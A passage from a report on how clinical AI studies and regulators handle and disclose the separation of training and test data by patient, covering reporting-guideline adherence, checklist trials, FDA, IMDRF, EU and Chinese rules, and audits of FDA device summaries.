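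A larger review suggests that reporting is improving in at least one field. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025) scored 325 studies and found that CLAIM scores rose over the years. But the methods section, where studies should describe the data split, averaged 19.8 out of 38, while the title and abstract received nearly full marks.

### Scores for TRIPOD+AI

Partheniadis and colleagues also scored papers against TRIPOD+AI. Average adherence among the 22 studies that used machine learning was 28.4%, and only one of the 22 met item 12a, which covers how a study used and partitioned its data. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (2026), a review of 30 studies of oesophageal cancer, found higher adherence, with a median of 65%, and 29 of the 30 studies described how they had used their data.

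The two sets of papers were probably scored under different rules, since the papers themselves can hardly have differed that much. Partheniadis and colleagues credited an item only if a paper reported every element of it. Item 12a mentions sample size requirements, and none of the 22 studies justified its sample size, so a strict scorer could fail nearly all of them on that point alone. Even a paper with a clear patient-level split might have failed.

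Other reviews report intermediate adherence or use a different measure. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) reports an average adherence of 60% across 28 cancer studies. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* (2025) reports that none of its 50 studies met all of the TRIPOD+AI criteria for methods, but a study could fail this test on a single item unrelated to data splitting.

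These figures provide little evidence about whether TRIPOD+AI has changed anything, because all 22 of the covid-19 studies appeared between 2020 and 2023, before the guideline existed. The 28.4% figure is useful mainly as a baseline for later comparisons, provided that later scorers use the same rules.

The 136-element scoring tool in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* could supply those rules. It automates some of the scoring and has separate versions for studies that develop a model, evaluate one or do both. It can also record whether authors confirmed that no patient was in more than one partition, which is part of the expanded checklist. Reviewers will need to publish the results for that element separately, because one element out of 136 would barely change the total score.

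### Checklists that authors fill in themselves

An editor could rely on authors' completed forms without rereading the whole paper if the forms were accurate. *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging* (Koçak, Keleş and Akinci D'Antonoli, 2024) tested this for CLAIM by examining 118 research papers that cited the checklist. Only 12 supplied a completed checklist. Another 70 claimed some form of adherence without supplying one, and 36 cited CLAIM for unrelated reasons.

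The team then checked each of the 12 checklists against its paper. On average they could confirm 81% of the authors' claims, with a range of 57% to 93% for individual papers. *Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* covered 117 papers, only seven of which included a self-completed form, and the median share of confirmed items was also 81%. Where authors had also graded the quality of their own studies, their scores were on average 7.2 points higher than the researchers' scores.

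Authors who submit a checklist voluntarily are probably more careful than most. If a journal required one, it would also receive checklists from authors who consider them a nuisance, and their answers might well be less accurate.

Even a confirmed answer could be wrong, because the researchers compared the form with the paper and not with the data. If an author repeated a dataset's inaccurate description of its split, the researchers would still have confirmed the claim.

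In the covid-19 studies, 16 of the 53 papers stated that they followed TRIPOD, but only seven included a completed checklist. Published checklists at least let readers find these mistakes. *Reporting checklists as compulsory supplements to artificial intelligence manuscript submissions* argues that journals should require a checklist and that reviewers should check it carefully. The commentary *Reporting checklists* (2025) notes that outsiders can't tell whether editors use reporting guidelines, because few journals publish the checklists or the reviews.

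### Comparisons before and after a guideline

Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, examined whether reporting improved after the 2015 version of TRIPOD. They compared 70 prediction model papers from seven leading general medical journals, published in either 2012–2014 or 2016–2017. The average share of TRIPOD items reported was 74% before and 76% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

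Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, also compared abstracts from before and after a guideline, in this case 214 abstracts about AI models in orthopaedics from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI and 308 from the 18 months after it.

| What the abstract reported | Before | After | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of performance | 96.7% | 98.4% | 0.35 |
| Numbers of participants and outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% | 0.11 |
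| Number of participants alone | 82.2% | 75.0% | 0.06 |
| Results with confidence intervals | 18.7% | 16.6% | 0.61 |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.89 |

None of the changes was statistically significant, and no abstract in either period met all four of Singh's criteria. The change in the second row could still be real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 16 percentage points. One person did all the scoring. None of the criteria concerned the split, because the TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts doesn't include the level at which data are split.

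The timing also made an effect harder to find. Researchers whose abstracts appeared in the summer of 2024 had probably finished their studies, and perhaps submitted their papers, before the guideline came out that April. Singh acknowledges this and notes that adherence to PRISMA, the guideline for systematic reviews, was still incomplete at least seven years after its publication.

Reporting is much more complete in trials of AI systems. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) scored 65 trials and found that the median trial reported 90% of the items on the AI checklist. But only ten of the 65 stated that they had used the guideline, and only three of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it. Most trials therefore reported these items without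 being required to. The study had no group of earlier trials for comparison, so it can't show how much CONSORT-AI improved reporting. CONSORT-AI also has no item on the training data, so a score of 90% implies nothing about patient overlap.

The most favourable evidence comes from journals that made a general checklist compulsory. Koçak, Keleş and Köse describe a surgical journal where reporting improved dramatically after it began to require completed forms for trials, observational studies and systematic reviews. Zhong and colleagues cite improvements in diagnostic accuracy studies and systematic reviews at *Radiology*, *European Radiology* and the *Korean Journal of Radiology* after similar changes. By contrast, they note that trial abstracts in interventional radiology did not obviously improve after an update to the relevant guideline, which journals endorsed to varying degrees. This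 suggests that compulsory forms improve reporting more than publishing a guideline alone.

#### Why these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a policy

All of these studies compare papers from different years, and a policy is only one of the things that change between years. If 40% of a journal's papers state the level of the split in the first year, and the figure rises by 4 points a year because more researchers learn about leakage, then the figure will be higher after the journal introduces a compulsory checklist in the fourth year, even if the checklist has no effect.

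| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory checklist | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Papers that state the level | 40% | 44% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 60% |

The average is 44% before the policy and 56% after it. A before-and-after study with enough papers would find this 12-point improvement statistically significant and might attribute it to the checklist.

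Clinical AI has had several such background changes at once. CLAIM came out in 2020, a year after PROBAST, while audits of leakage in brain imaging were attracting attention and deep learning was replacing older methods. A policy can also change which papers a journal receives, since authors who dislike the form can submit elsewhere. The journal's average reporting score would then rise even if no author reported anything differently. Scorers usually know when a paper was published, and may read later papers more generously if they expect an improvement.

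Comparing a journal that changed its rules with similar journals that did not would help separate the policy's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. If reporting rose from 40% to 60% at the journal with the new policy and from 40% to 52% at the others, the policy's effect would be closer to 8 points than to 20. This estimate assumes that reporting would otherwise have followed the same trend at all the journals, an assumption that only random assignment can avoid.

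### Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, manuscripts are randomly assigned to follow the new rule or not. Both groups go through the same journal in the same months, so background trends affect them equally. The main experiments of this kind tested guidelines for other types of research.

In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) worked with the journal *PLOS ONE* to test a checklist based on ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal research. They randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts either to the journal's normal process or to one that required authors to complete the checklist. No accepted paper in either group complied fully with the guideline. The checklist clearly improved compliance with only one item, on how the animals were housed and cared for, which rose from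 52% to 74% of papers.

Reminding peer reviewers of reporting guideline items also did not make published papers more complete in two randomised trials, one with reports of clinical trials and one with trial protocols. In these trials, described in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness in Published Articles* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023), some reviewers received a short message listing the ten most important items to look for.

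These results strongly suggest that a form or an email is not enough to improve reporting. They are better evidence than the favourable figures from the surgical and radiology journals, which could reflect background trends or closer attention from editors. But they don't settle the matter for clinical AI. Animal researchers may have known about ARRIVE and ignored it, while many imaging researchers may never have thought about the level at which they split their data. A question on a form can do more for researchers who have overlooked the issue.

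The one item that improved in the *PLOS ONE* trial, animal housing, also gives some reason for hope. Authors know how they housed their animals and can add this in a sentence, without doing any new work. Similarly, a team that knows the level at which it split its data can report it in about ten words. Other checklist items, such as a justification of the sample size, are hard to supply if nobody thought about them before the study began. A form might therefore improve reporting of the split more than it improves reporting overall, but only if it has a line for the split, as CLAIM's does.

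### Better reporting with the same splits

A journal policy can get authors to report the level at which they split their data without changing how they split it. Suppose researchers in a field publish 100 papers a year, splitting the data by patient in 60 and by image in 40. After journals require authors to state the level, all 100 papers might report it, with the data still split by image in 40 of them.

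| | Before the requirement | After the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-level splits, stated | 27 | 48 |
| Patient-level splits, not stated | 33 | 12 |
| Image-level splits, stated | 3 | 22 |
| Image-level splits, not stated | 37 | 18 |
| Papers that state the level | 30 | 70 |
| Papers with a patient-level split | 60 | 60 |

Adherence rises from 30% to 70%, but the number of sound splits stays at 60. Among papers that state the level, the share with a patient-level split falls from 27 in 30 (90%) to 48 in 70 (69%), so someone who looked only at those papers would think that practice had become worse.

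Readers would still gain a lot. They could identify 22 papers with inflated results instead of three, and systematic reviewers would have 30 unclear papers instead of 70. Reporting guidelines are supposed to achieve this. But a journal would be mistaken to advertise the rise in adherence as an improvement in the quality of its research.

Studies that report more tend to get better ratings for their methods. In *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection*, studies with a low risk of bias reported 84% of the MI-CLAIM items and the others reported 63%. Part of this link is circular, because reviewers rate a study from what its authors report. The comparison also doesn't show whether a checklist made anyone more careful or whether careful teams write fuller papers anyway.

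A checklist item on data splitting could lead to better splits if authors saw it early enough. A team that reads "Level at which partitions are disjoint" before it trains a model can easily group its images by patient. If the team first reads the item when submitting its paper, it has already finished its experiments, and splitting by patient would mean retraining every model and probably reporting a lower accuracy. Some teams will do this, but many will write "image level" and hope that the reviewer doesn't object. Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that authors who use guidelines early in a project benefit more from them, which supports asking researchers about splitting when they apply for funding or ethical approval.

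An editor can also change how studies split their data by refusing papers whose test patients were in the training set, or by requiring a second result from a patient-level split. Because this is a rule about methods, a journal would have to adopt it separately from any reporting guideline. It would be hard to apply to datasets without patient identifiers.

Journals could test the weaker measure with fairly little effort. An imaging journal could randomly assign manuscripts to two groups and ask one group's authors a single question: "Did any patient contribute data to more than one partition, and how do you know?" In the dental review by Hashim and colleagues, about 25% of papers confirmed a patient-level split. If the question raised that figure to 50%, a trial with about 58 accepted papers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The journal could also record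 how many teams changed their split after being asked.

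## What regulators require and how much of it becomes public

A company that sells a clinical AI model usually tells its regulator much more about its data than it tells the public, and regulators can keep a product off the market until they get the answers they want. But none of the binding laws described below requires companies to split their data by patient. Only a set of voluntary principles lists patients as a possible source of dependence between training and test data.

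Laws and regulations bind companies. Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Principles describe good practice, and nobody enforces them directly. In FDA guidance, the word "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement.

### The principle that names patients

FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), written with Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), lists ten principles, including that training and test sets should be independent. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group through which regulators from many countries coordinate their rules, adopted its own version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. Its principle 4 is that makers should consider and address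 every potential source of dependence, including "factors related to patients, sites, and data acquisition".

The three sources need different remedies. A random split by image addresses none of them. Splitting one hospital's scans by patient keeps any patient from appearing in both sets, but the sets still share a site and probably its scanners. Testing at a second hospital removes the shared site and nearly all shared patients, but if both hospitals use the same brand of scanner, a model that relies on that brand's quirks will still appear to perform well.

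The IMDRF lists patients as a factor to consider when separating training and test sets, but it does not require a patient-level split. It asks only that the sets be "appropriately" independent, which leaves room for models that follow the same patients over time. But a team that split its images at random, without grouping them by patient, could not honestly claim to have addressed patient factors.

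The principles have no legal force. The IMDRF describes them as a call to action for standards bodies and regulators. Principle 9 covers what users should be told about a device, including the study methodology and the characteristics of the training and test data, but it does not mention how the manufacturer separated the training data from the test data. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) builds on the principles. Its appendices link them to the stages of a device's life cycle and list elements for its labelling.

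### Radiology devices and the reuse of test data

The FDA gives more detailed advice on computer-assisted detection devices, which mark places on a scan that may be abnormal, in two final guidance documents from September 2022. The documents do not cover software that estimates how likely a disease is or sorts patients by urgency.

The binding rules for these devices do not cover the data split. Through a process known as 510(k), a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. It must also meet the special controls for this class of device, which are standards for image communication, image compression and display test patterns. The FDA addresses training and test data only in guidance. In its guidance on submissions, it recommends that companies describe the patients, sites and equipment behind both databases, and give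 a history of how they built and used each one.

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers studies of doctors using the device and recommends that the cases in these studies be independent of those used in development. The FDA uses "cases" as another word for patient data, but does not specify whether two examinations of one patient count as one case or two. If they count as two, a company could use one examination in development and the other in the study, and still consider the cases independent.

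The guidance is much more specific about test data that a company uses more than once. Reusing test data can inflate measured accuracy even if no patient is in both the training and test sets. If a model is right on 80% of patients and the test set has 400 patients, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. If the company tests ten equally good versions on those patients and their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 83% on average, which is 1.54 standard errors too high. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but it grows as the company tests more versions.

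The FDA accepts that test data are hard to collect and discourages reuse without ruling it out. A company that wants to reuse cases should show that this does not introduce unreasonable bias, and the FDA recommends these controls:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time, and retire cases from outdated equipment.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times any case can serve in a test.
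- Put a "firewall" around the data, so that developers see only summary results.
- Log who used the data, when, under what test conditions and with what results.
- Recruit new doctors to read the scans in each study.

The company should also keep an audit trail, partly to establish that no leakage occurred between the training and test sets and partly to reveal earlier uses of the test set, including results it never reported to the FDA. This goes further than any of the reporting guidelines, most of which accept a description or a confirmation. The FDA also recommends separate results for reused and new cases, to see whether the model has adapted to the reused ones. A company could do the same for returning and new patients, which would show the effect of patient overlap directly.

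### The 2025 draft for all AI devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) extends advice on data to every kind of device that uses AI. The agency issued it as a draft on 7 January 2025. It was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the FDA listed finalising it among its top priorities for the following year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Companies can read it as a sign of what reviewers look for, but it is not yet the agency's settled position.

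Under the draft's recommendations on independence, companies should describe how they divided the development data into training, tuning and "tuning evaluation" sets, and how they used each. ("Tuning evaluation" data measure a model during development, before the final test.) They should also explain the controls that kept the test data away from the development process and justify why the test is a robust external one, since test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. At least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for the clinical test.

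The recommendations do not name the patient as the unit of separation, probably because external testing is the stricter standard and usually brings in new patients. But external testing does not always prevent overlap, as with the brain tumour datasets that share patients. The words "in general" also allow exceptions, and a company that tests at a single site most needs to be asked about patient overlap.

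The draft's advice on statistics does cover patients. If the test data include several observations per patient, companies should allow for the similarity between them when they calculate confidence intervals. Suppose a test set has 800 images from 200 patients, four each, and the model is right on 90%. Treating the images as unrelated gives a margin of error of about ±2.1 points. If the correlation between results from the same patient is 0.5, the variance is 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, and the correct margin is ±3.3 points. The FDA could have applied the same reasoning to the data split, because images from the same patient are also too similar to be divided between the training and test sets.

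The draft warns that leakage can create uncertainty about a device's true performance, and cites the 2019 version of PROBAST in support, although none of that tool's questions mentions leakage. For pretrained models, it says companies should specify the pretraining dataset and how they obtained the model, which could be hard for a company that builds on a commercial language model. The IMDRF notes the same difficulty for makers of generative devices, who may rely on models whose origins they do not control.

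### What an American device summary contains

A company that uses the 510(k) route must supply either a summary or a statement. The federal regulation on summaries (21 CFR 807.92) requires enough detail to explain why the new device is equivalent to the predicate. The summary describes the device, its intended use and its technology, and briefly covers any tests on which the decision relies. The regulation does not mention training data. In a statement (21 CFR 807.93), the company instead promises to send the safety and effectiveness information within 30 days to anyone who asks for it, without patient identifiers, trade secrets or confidential commercial information. For the riskiest devices, which need premarket approval, the FDA must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data.

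In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends adding information about AI to these public summaries. The table compares that information with what companies should submit privately and with a sample summary the FDA wrote for an imaginary device. The device screens for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

| Subject | Recommended in the private submission | Recommended in the public summary | In the specimen summary |
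|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the development data | Each subset and its use | Size and source of the datasets | 30,000 patients, split 50/20/30 |
| Sites | Names, used consistently throughout | Source of the data | Hospitals A and B for training; sites A to E for testing |
| Separation of test data | Controls that kept developers away from the data | How the company ensured independence | A statement that the datasets are independent |
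| Pretrained models | Dataset and how the company obtained the model | Not listed | Nothing |

The public summary should describe "how independence of test data from training data was ensured". A company could do this in one sentence, by stating that no patient was in both sets. The FDA's own example states only that the model was "trained from a dataset independent from the test dataset", so companies that copy it will not tell readers whether the sets share patients.

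The specimen also labels the training hospitals A and B, and the test sites A, B, C, D and E. If the letters refer to the same places in both lists, two of the five test sites also supplied training data, and some of their patients could be in both sets. Those two sites account for about 41% of the test sample. The letters are probably placeholders, but a reader of a real summary labelled this way could not tell whether the same letter meant the same hospital.

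Still, the specimen has details that would be useful in a real summary. It counts patients as well as recordings. The study paired each patient's most recent ECG with a heart scan, so each person appears once in the test set. The specimen also reports results by site. The model detected 83.6% of cases at site A and 85.1% at site B, compared with 84.1% to 85.4% at the other three, so it shows no sign of doing better where its training data might have included the same patients. These figures are invented, but a real company could supply the same table without naming any hospital.

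### Predictive tools in health records

A separate American rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools that come with certified health record software, such as a score that warns of sepsis. The rule dates from January 2024, and the federal office for health information technology enforces it through its certification programme. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users a list of facts about each tool, including who was eligible for the training data and how well the tool performed on test data from the same source and on data from elsewhere. Developers may mark the results from elsewhere as unavailable.

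Separating internal from external results helps a hospital see when a good score came only from the developer's own data. But the list does not include the level at which the data were split, so a developer who split records by visit could report an inflated internal score and still comply fully. Users of the software can see the list, while the public gets only a summary of how the developer manages the risks of its tools.

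In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. If the change takes effect, hospitals will have to negotiate for the information in their contracts. The 2024 list may therefore no longer apply when this report is read.

### The European Union

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes a medical device with AI as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. For high-risk devices, Article 10 requires makers to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Makers must also manage how they collect, label and clean the data, and check the data for biases.

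The Act defines validation data as data for tuning a model and testing data as data for an independent evaluation before sale. The FDA uses "validation" to mean the final test, so a company that files the same document under the Act and with the FDA could easily confuse a reviewer. The word "independent" is the closest the Act comes to ruling out patient overlap, but the definition does not mention patients. A company could argue that unseen images are independent even if they come from patients whose other images were used to develop the model.

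Under Annex IV, makers must document where the training data came from, how they selected, labelled and cleaned it, and how and on what data they tested the system. They must also keep signed and dated test reports. An inspector would therefore have good grounds to ask about the data split, but the Annex does not specifically require makers to state its level, such as patient or image. The documentation goes to the notified body, a private organisation that certifies devices, and to authorities that request it. Hospitals receive instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, include information about the datasets. The Act's public database mainly covers other uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and device makers generally do not have to register there.

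The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The date and scope in force depend on whether, and in what form, legislators have adopted those proposals.

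The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) already applies, regardless of what happens to the AI Act. It requires makers to evaluate a device clinically and to develop software according to the state of the art, but it has no provision on training and test data. Makers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in class III, the highest risk class. Most diagnostic software is in class IIa or IIb, so outsiders may have only the maker's own publications to read. Software that analyses blood or tissue comes under a separate regulation, which requires a public summary for its two highest risk classes. Those classes include tests for cancer, so a model that finds tumours on pathology slides may need a summary, while one that finds them on CT scans does not.

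### Britain and China

Britain's device regulations predate this kind of software and do not cover the data split. The MHRA addresses the subject in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), its edition of the principles it wrote with the FDA and Health Canada. The MHRA labels it guidance, and it creates no duty to submit or publish anything.

China's device regulator gives more concrete guidance to companies applying to register a device. Its 2022 guideline for reviewing AI devices calls for training, tuning and test sets with no samples in common, and for makers to verify this with a duplicate check that they show the reviewer. A thorough check would have caught the copied brain tumour images that Duong and colleagues found, but it would miss two different scans of the same person because it looks for duplicate samples rather than shared patients.

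The table sets out the main texts by what the maker does, what the regulator receives and what outsiders can read.

| Text and legal force | What the maker does about the split | What the regulator receives | What outsiders can read | Patients named in connection with the split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine learning practice, 2021 and 2025 (principle) | Makes training and test sets independent | Nothing specified | Nothing specified about the split | Yes, as a source of dependence |
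| FDA radiology guidance, 2022 (final guidance) | Uses independent cases; controls reuse | Database histories; evidence that reuse is sound | Nothing about the split | No, "cases" |
| FDA draft, 2025 (draft guidance) | Keeps test data from developers; generally uses new sites | Full description of the split and controls | How the maker ensured independence | No |
| HTI-1, 2024 (binding on certified developers) | No rule on method | Proof that the software displays the list | Users see internal and external results | No |
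| AI Act, 2024 (binding, with dates under revision) | Uses testing data for independent evaluation | Technical documentation | Hospitals get instructions for use | No |
| Chinese guideline, 2022 (guidance) | Shares no samples; checks for duplicates | Result of the check | Nothing specified about the split | No, "samples" |

### Confidentiality and disclosure

Companies have sound reasons to keep some of this private. Collecting and labelling medical data is expensive, and a rival could copy the work more cheaply if it knew which hospitals supplied the data, how the company chose the cases and who labelled them. Contracts with hospitals may forbid naming them, and naming a site with few patients could help someone identify individuals. Lawmakers accept much of this, so companies may leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of American summaries, and both European regulations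 require authorities to protect confidential information.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

Disclosure matters because hospitals and patients bear the consequences if an accuracy figure is wrong. A hospital that buys a model needs to know whether its score came from new patients, and it cannot learn this from authorisation alone. The FDA reports that the public has consistently asked for more information about how the agency authorises AI devices and how companies design and test them. It expects more openness to increase trust. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, another joint text with the FDA and Health Canada, builds on the principle that users should get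 clear, essential information.

Disclosure conflicts much less with commercial secrecy when the question is only about patient overlap. The sentence "No patient contributed data to both the training and test sets" reveals nothing a competitor could use. Patient counts for each set reveal slightly more, but the FDA includes them in its specimen. A company can keep hospital names secret by identifying each site with the same letter throughout. It has a much stronger claim to secrecy over its methods for selecting and labelling cases, which readers do not need in order to judge the split.

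Outsiders would still have to take the sentence on trust, since only someone with both lists of patients can check it. The regulator is best placed to do so, because companies already send it confidential material. Reviewers could ask for coded patient identifiers for each set, compare them, and record the check in the public decision. This would work for a company's own data, but not for pretraining data that the company has never seen.

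## Whether device summaries disclose more than they did

Public summaries of American AI devices mention testing at several hospitals more often than they used to, but no large study seems to have counted how many rule out patient overlap. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 each drew on hundreds of these summaries, but none recorded whether the company had separated its training and test data by patient or site.

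In the newest study, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), Salih, Díaz and colleagues searched 1,105 summaries for keywords and then checked by hand for evidence of six principles, such as fairness and robustness. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026), Li, He and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 summaries and compared a sample of its answers with human ones. In the other two studies, both published in JAMA Network journals, researchers read the documents themselves. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered 691.

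| Study | Devices cleared | Training data | Test data | Separation by patient or site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salih and colleagues | 2021 to 2025 | No item | 33.5% of the 519 summaries analysed had evidence of testing across sites, cohorts, devices or outside datasets | No item |
| Li and colleagues | 1995 to July 2025 | No item | Mentions of testing at several sites rose from 20% to over 50% | No item |
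| Windecker and colleagues | Up to August 2024 | No item | 55.9% reported a clinical performance study | No item |
| Lin and colleagues | 1995 to July 2023 | Unclear | 46.7% gave a sample size, 18.4% the number of sites | No item |

All four studies used the FDA's list of AI devices, so many of the same summaries appear in several of them. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones.

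### Size and source of the training data

The entry for Lin and colleagues is "unclear" because the paper describes the same figure in two ways. The abstract says that 53.3% of devices did not report a "training sample size", while the results section says that 53.3% did not report "sample sizes", alongside the number of sites and the study design. The second description fits a clinical test better. A reader who sees only the abstract might conclude that nearly half of the summaries give the size of the training set, but the study probably didn't measure that share.

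Chen and colleagues did look for training data in a smaller study of 24 devices that the FDA had cleared for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. For 12 of them, they found no information on the training or validation data in FDA summaries or journal articles, according to OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA Cleared Clinical AI or Machine Learning Devices*. They were mainly interested in whether the patients were representative, and AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* quotes them as calling openness about demographics "essential to understanding performance variability". The information on the other 12 devices could be as little as an average age, which would not show how the company divided its data.

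### Size and source of the test data

Companies seem to report the size of their test data about as often as they did several years ago. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* cites a finding by the news outlet STAT that 73 of 161 AI products (45%) authorised between 2012 and 2020 had disclosed how much patient data the company used for validation. Lin and colleagues found a similar 46.7% up to mid-2023. But the two counts share many devices, so the totals could hide an improvement among the newest ones.

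When companies give a sample size, it is often small. Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 and a range of 5 to 374,160. As in journal papers, the number is hard to interpret if a summary doesn't specify whether it counts images or patients.

Reporting on the source of the test data has changed more clearly. Wu and colleagues read 130 summaries by hand for a 2021 paper and found few multi-site studies. Li and colleagues repeated this on the larger set and found that mentions of multi-site testing rose from 20% to over 50%. Prospective testing, in which researchers collect the data after the study begins, stayed at around 10%.

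The language model's errors are unlikely to explain the rise. Compared with the labels from Wu and colleagues, it correctly flagged 90% of the multi-site studies and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. If those rates held throughout, a measured share of 20% would correspond to a true share of (0.20 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or about 7%, and a measured 50% to about 47%. The corrected rise is therefore larger than the measured one. The 7% estimate is very uncertain, because a slightly different false alarm rate would change it a lot.

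Lin and colleagues found that only 18.4% of summaries gave the number of sites. This looks inconsistent with Li and colleagues' finding, but the two studies cover different periods and use different definitions. For example, a summary that mentions "several hospitals" without a number could count as multi-site for Li and colleagues, but Lin and colleagues would have no number to record.

Testing at several sites makes patient overlap less likely only if those sites did not also supply training data, and none of the four studies compared the list of test sites with the list of training sites.

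Windecker and colleagues found that the summaries for 180 of the 903 devices (19.9%) did not even specify whether the company had done a clinical performance study, while another 218 (24.1%) stated that it had not. Some devices don't need such a study, such as software that sorts scans into work lists. Of the 505 summaries that reported a study, 259 did not give its design, and only 183 gave a figure for sensitivity, the share of true cases that the device detects.

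Other work has focused on who was in the test data. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 692 devices and found that 3.6% of summaries reported race or ethnicity, while 81.6% omitted patients' ages. Salih and colleagues cite this review with two newer papers on gaps in transparency. Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, evaluate how openly companies describe their models' characteristics. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers only devices from 2024 and found that companies reported performance and demographics inconsistently.

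### Comparing summaries from before and after 2021

In 2021 the FDA called for more transparency about AI devices, and that October it published its principles of good machine learning practice, which include keeping training and test sets independent. Lin and colleagues compared 437 devices cleared before 2021 with 254 cleared in 2021 or later. The following disclosure items differed significantly between the two groups.

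| Item | Before 2021 | 2021 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Test or validation data available online | 2% | 28% |
| Results for subgroups such as men and women | 3% | 19% |
| Whether the data were prospective or retrospective | 39% | 52% |
| Statistical measures of efficacy | 24% | 36% |
| Clinical outcomes | 1% | 11% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 37% | 13% |
| A related peer-reviewed paper | 44% | 32% |

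Disclosure improved on five items and worsened on two. If each item counted for one point, the average device would have scored 1.49 out of 7 before 2021 and 1.92 afterwards. The gain of 0.43 points is 6% of the scale, equivalent to 43 in every 100 companies disclosing one more item. It would probably be a smaller share of a scale that included every item, because the table omits items with no significant difference, such as the type of study design and health risks.

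The total also combines large changes in opposite directions. The biggest gain was in data available online, which could help reveal patient overlap if companies released identifiers for both the training and test data. The fall in peer-reviewed papers is partly due to timing, since the team gathered its data between July 2023 and January 2024, which left little time for a device cleared in early 2023 to appear in a journal.

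#### What else changed

The guidance is only one possible explanation for these differences. The earlier group covers more than 25 years and the later one about two and a half, so gradual improvement since the 1990s would also produce a difference between them. The 2021 cut-off is early for measuring the principles' effect. Devices cleared between January and October 2021 count as "after", although the principles did not exist yet, and companies whose devices came out in 2022 had probably finished much of their testing by then.

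*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA authorised 232 AI devices up to the end of 2019, 406 from 2020 to 2022 and 792 from 2023 to 2025. Many of the companies must have been new to the process. The devices were changing too, and a shift from scanners with an AI feature to standalone software could change what summaries contain. Lin and colleagues counted electrical safety tests among the safety assessments, and standalone software has no electrical parts. This might explain some of the fall in reported safety assessments, but they did not test it.

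Li and colleagues note that their method would also work on devices without AI, so researchers could use those devices as a comparison group and check whether mentions of multi-site testing rose among them too. Devices that do not learn from data have no training set, so they can't serve as a comparison for reporting of the data split. Researchers could instead compare a company's summaries for successive versions of the same product, which would at least keep the type of device constant.

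#### The trend from 2021 to 2025

Salih and colleagues had no earlier group to compare with, so they looked for a trend within the five years. They defined high transparency as evidence for at least three of their six principles, which 24.7% of the 519 summaries had. The odds of reaching that level rose by an estimated 2% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a 12% fall to a 19% rise. If 24% of summaries had reached it in 2021, this would mean about 25% in 2025, with a range of 16% to 39%. The study found no evidence of improvement, but a moderate one is still possible.

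The share of summaries with evidence for the fairness principle, such as separate results for men and women, rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, in line with the improvement that Lin and colleagues found. The share with evidence for the usability principle fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

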